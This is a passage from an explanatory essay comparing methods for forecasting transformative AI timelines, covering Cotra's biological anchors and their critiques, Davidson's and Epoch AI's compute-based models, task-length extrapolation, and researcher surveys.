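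Yudkowsky made a similar objection to Cotra. He suspected that a network like GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, even if developers made it as large as she proposed. Models have since improved much further than that, but developers also changed how they train them, so their progress doesn't show what scaling alone would have done. It does count against his expectation that neural networks were near a dead end.

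His more general point still holds. Cotra's method estimates how much computation one route to transformative AI would need if that route works, but we can't learn from biology whether it does work, or whether engineers will find a route that needs less.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method but still thinks the anchors are useful. He argues that once developers can afford one route to transformative AI, they will probably have taken that route or found a cheaper one. If a new kind of AI arrived sooner, the forecast date would be too late, but the claim that transformative AI should arrive by roughly that date would still hold.

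This answers the objection that engineers may do better than biology, but not the objection that the computation-heavy route may never work. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to the networks of the time would probably work, given enough computation and decades of further improvements, while Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't.

Cotra also treated her median as a rough central estimate, not purely as a bound, because problems with data, testing or regulation could delay AI after the computation became affordable. She expected the model's probabilities to be too high for years as close as 2025 and too low for years as distant as 2075. People who used her analysis reached very different conclusions. Karnofsky's median was about 40 years away, while some people he knew had medians of 15 years or less.

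### Is evolution really an upper bound?

10^41 FLOP is not a safe upper limit if it is meant to cover rerunning evolution. A rerun might have to simulate the animals' surroundings and growth, and human intelligence may have evolved on Earth partly by luck.

Cotra argues mainly from the size of a 10^41 FLOP training run, which would be almost 20 orders of magnitude larger than anything a developer could reasonably have afforded in 2020. That is enough computation to train a model more than 100 million times the size of the largest models of that time, on far more data than existing trends suggested it would need. She doubted that even experts could be confident that such a run would fail, since most had never considered one. She therefore gave only a 10% chance that training would take more computation than the evolution anchor, though she thought 25% was defensible.

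This is a reasonable argument for a loose upper bound, but it barely depends on evolution. It would be almost as convincing for 10^39 or 10^43 FLOP. It also relies on nobody knowing that the run would fail, which is weaker than evidence that it would succeed. If gradient descent can't find an efficient learner, a larger run may fail in the same way. For 2020, 25% seems a fairer allowance than 10%.

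The bound looks stronger now that developers have built systems that can do hours of skilled work with perhaps 10^30 effective FLOP. A total of 10^41 is 100 billion times more, and that much extra computation, along with the research that would accompany it, seems very likely to be enough. But a bound this loose is mainly useful as evidence against the view that human-like AI is centuries away. It gives someone who expects human-like AI in 2030 no reason to change the date to 2050.

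The lifetime anchor is even less reliable as a lower bound, and Cotra allowed that later algorithms might need less than one lifetime's computation.

### What newer forecasts use instead

Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy focuses on the gap between partial and full automation rather than on a single threshold. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. The model then simulates how investment and AI's own contributions to research would close the gap. It still depends on the choice of reference point, though less visibly. It requires an estimate of the compute needed for full automation, originally 10^36 FLOP, which lies between Cotra's medium- and long-horizon anchors. Davidson also based the size of the gap partly on how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

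Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects computation to the wider economy. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute. More compute for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more compute for running AI provides more digital workers to do them. Their output then pays for further investment. *GATE* credits Moravec and Cotra with inspiring its link between computation and automation.

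Users of *GATE* can change how much computation full automation requires. This makes it easy to test different views, but the model doesn't show which value is right. The same equations will produce different economic forecasts if the requirement is based on evolution rather than a human lifetime. *GATE* also uses one number for all progress in algorithms, so it can't represent a new kind of learner that greatly reduces the computation needed for some tasks without affecting others.

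Epoch AI's direct approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed in 2023, uses scaling laws rather than biology. These laws describe how a model's predictions of text improve with training compute. As the predictions improve, a judge needs more text to tell the model's writing from a person's.

Suppose a model falls short of perfect prediction by 0.001 bits per token. To be 100 to 1 sure whether a person or the model wrote a text, a perfect judge needs about 6.6 bits of evidence, and so must read about 6,600 tokens, or some ten pages. If a model that could imitate people over that length could also do the work we care about, the scaling law gives an upper limit on the computation needed. The forecaster then has to choose a length of text instead of an animal or a brain. Ten pages might be enough for a short report, while a research project could take thousands. The method also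 assumes that the scaling law holds far beyond the largest models tested.

Another approach is to extrapolate the length of tasks that AI can complete. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumes that this length doubles every 170 days. At that rate, in about four years AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. According to the post, growth in computation may slow towards the end of that period, but task lengths could also start to grow faster than exponentially.

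This method doesn't require an estimate of the FLOP needed for human-like AI, though its trend still depends on growing computation. Its equivalent of an anchor is the length of task an AI must be able to complete to count as human-like. Extending that length from a month to a year delays the forecast by 1.7 years, and extending it from a month to 32 years delays it by about four. If the doubling continues, the choice of task length therefore matters much less than the choice between the lifetime and evolution anchors. It is harder to tell whether a system that can finish a set of well-defined month-long tasks could also do a person's job.

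*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and forecasts based on computation now have central estimates in the 2030s. It also notes that influential models have had little independent validation, and that there are few resolved forecasts to check them against.

The definition of the target can change a forecast even more than the choice of anchor. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. This 69-year difference is about twice the longest gap between the lifetime and evolution anchors at any of the growth rates above.
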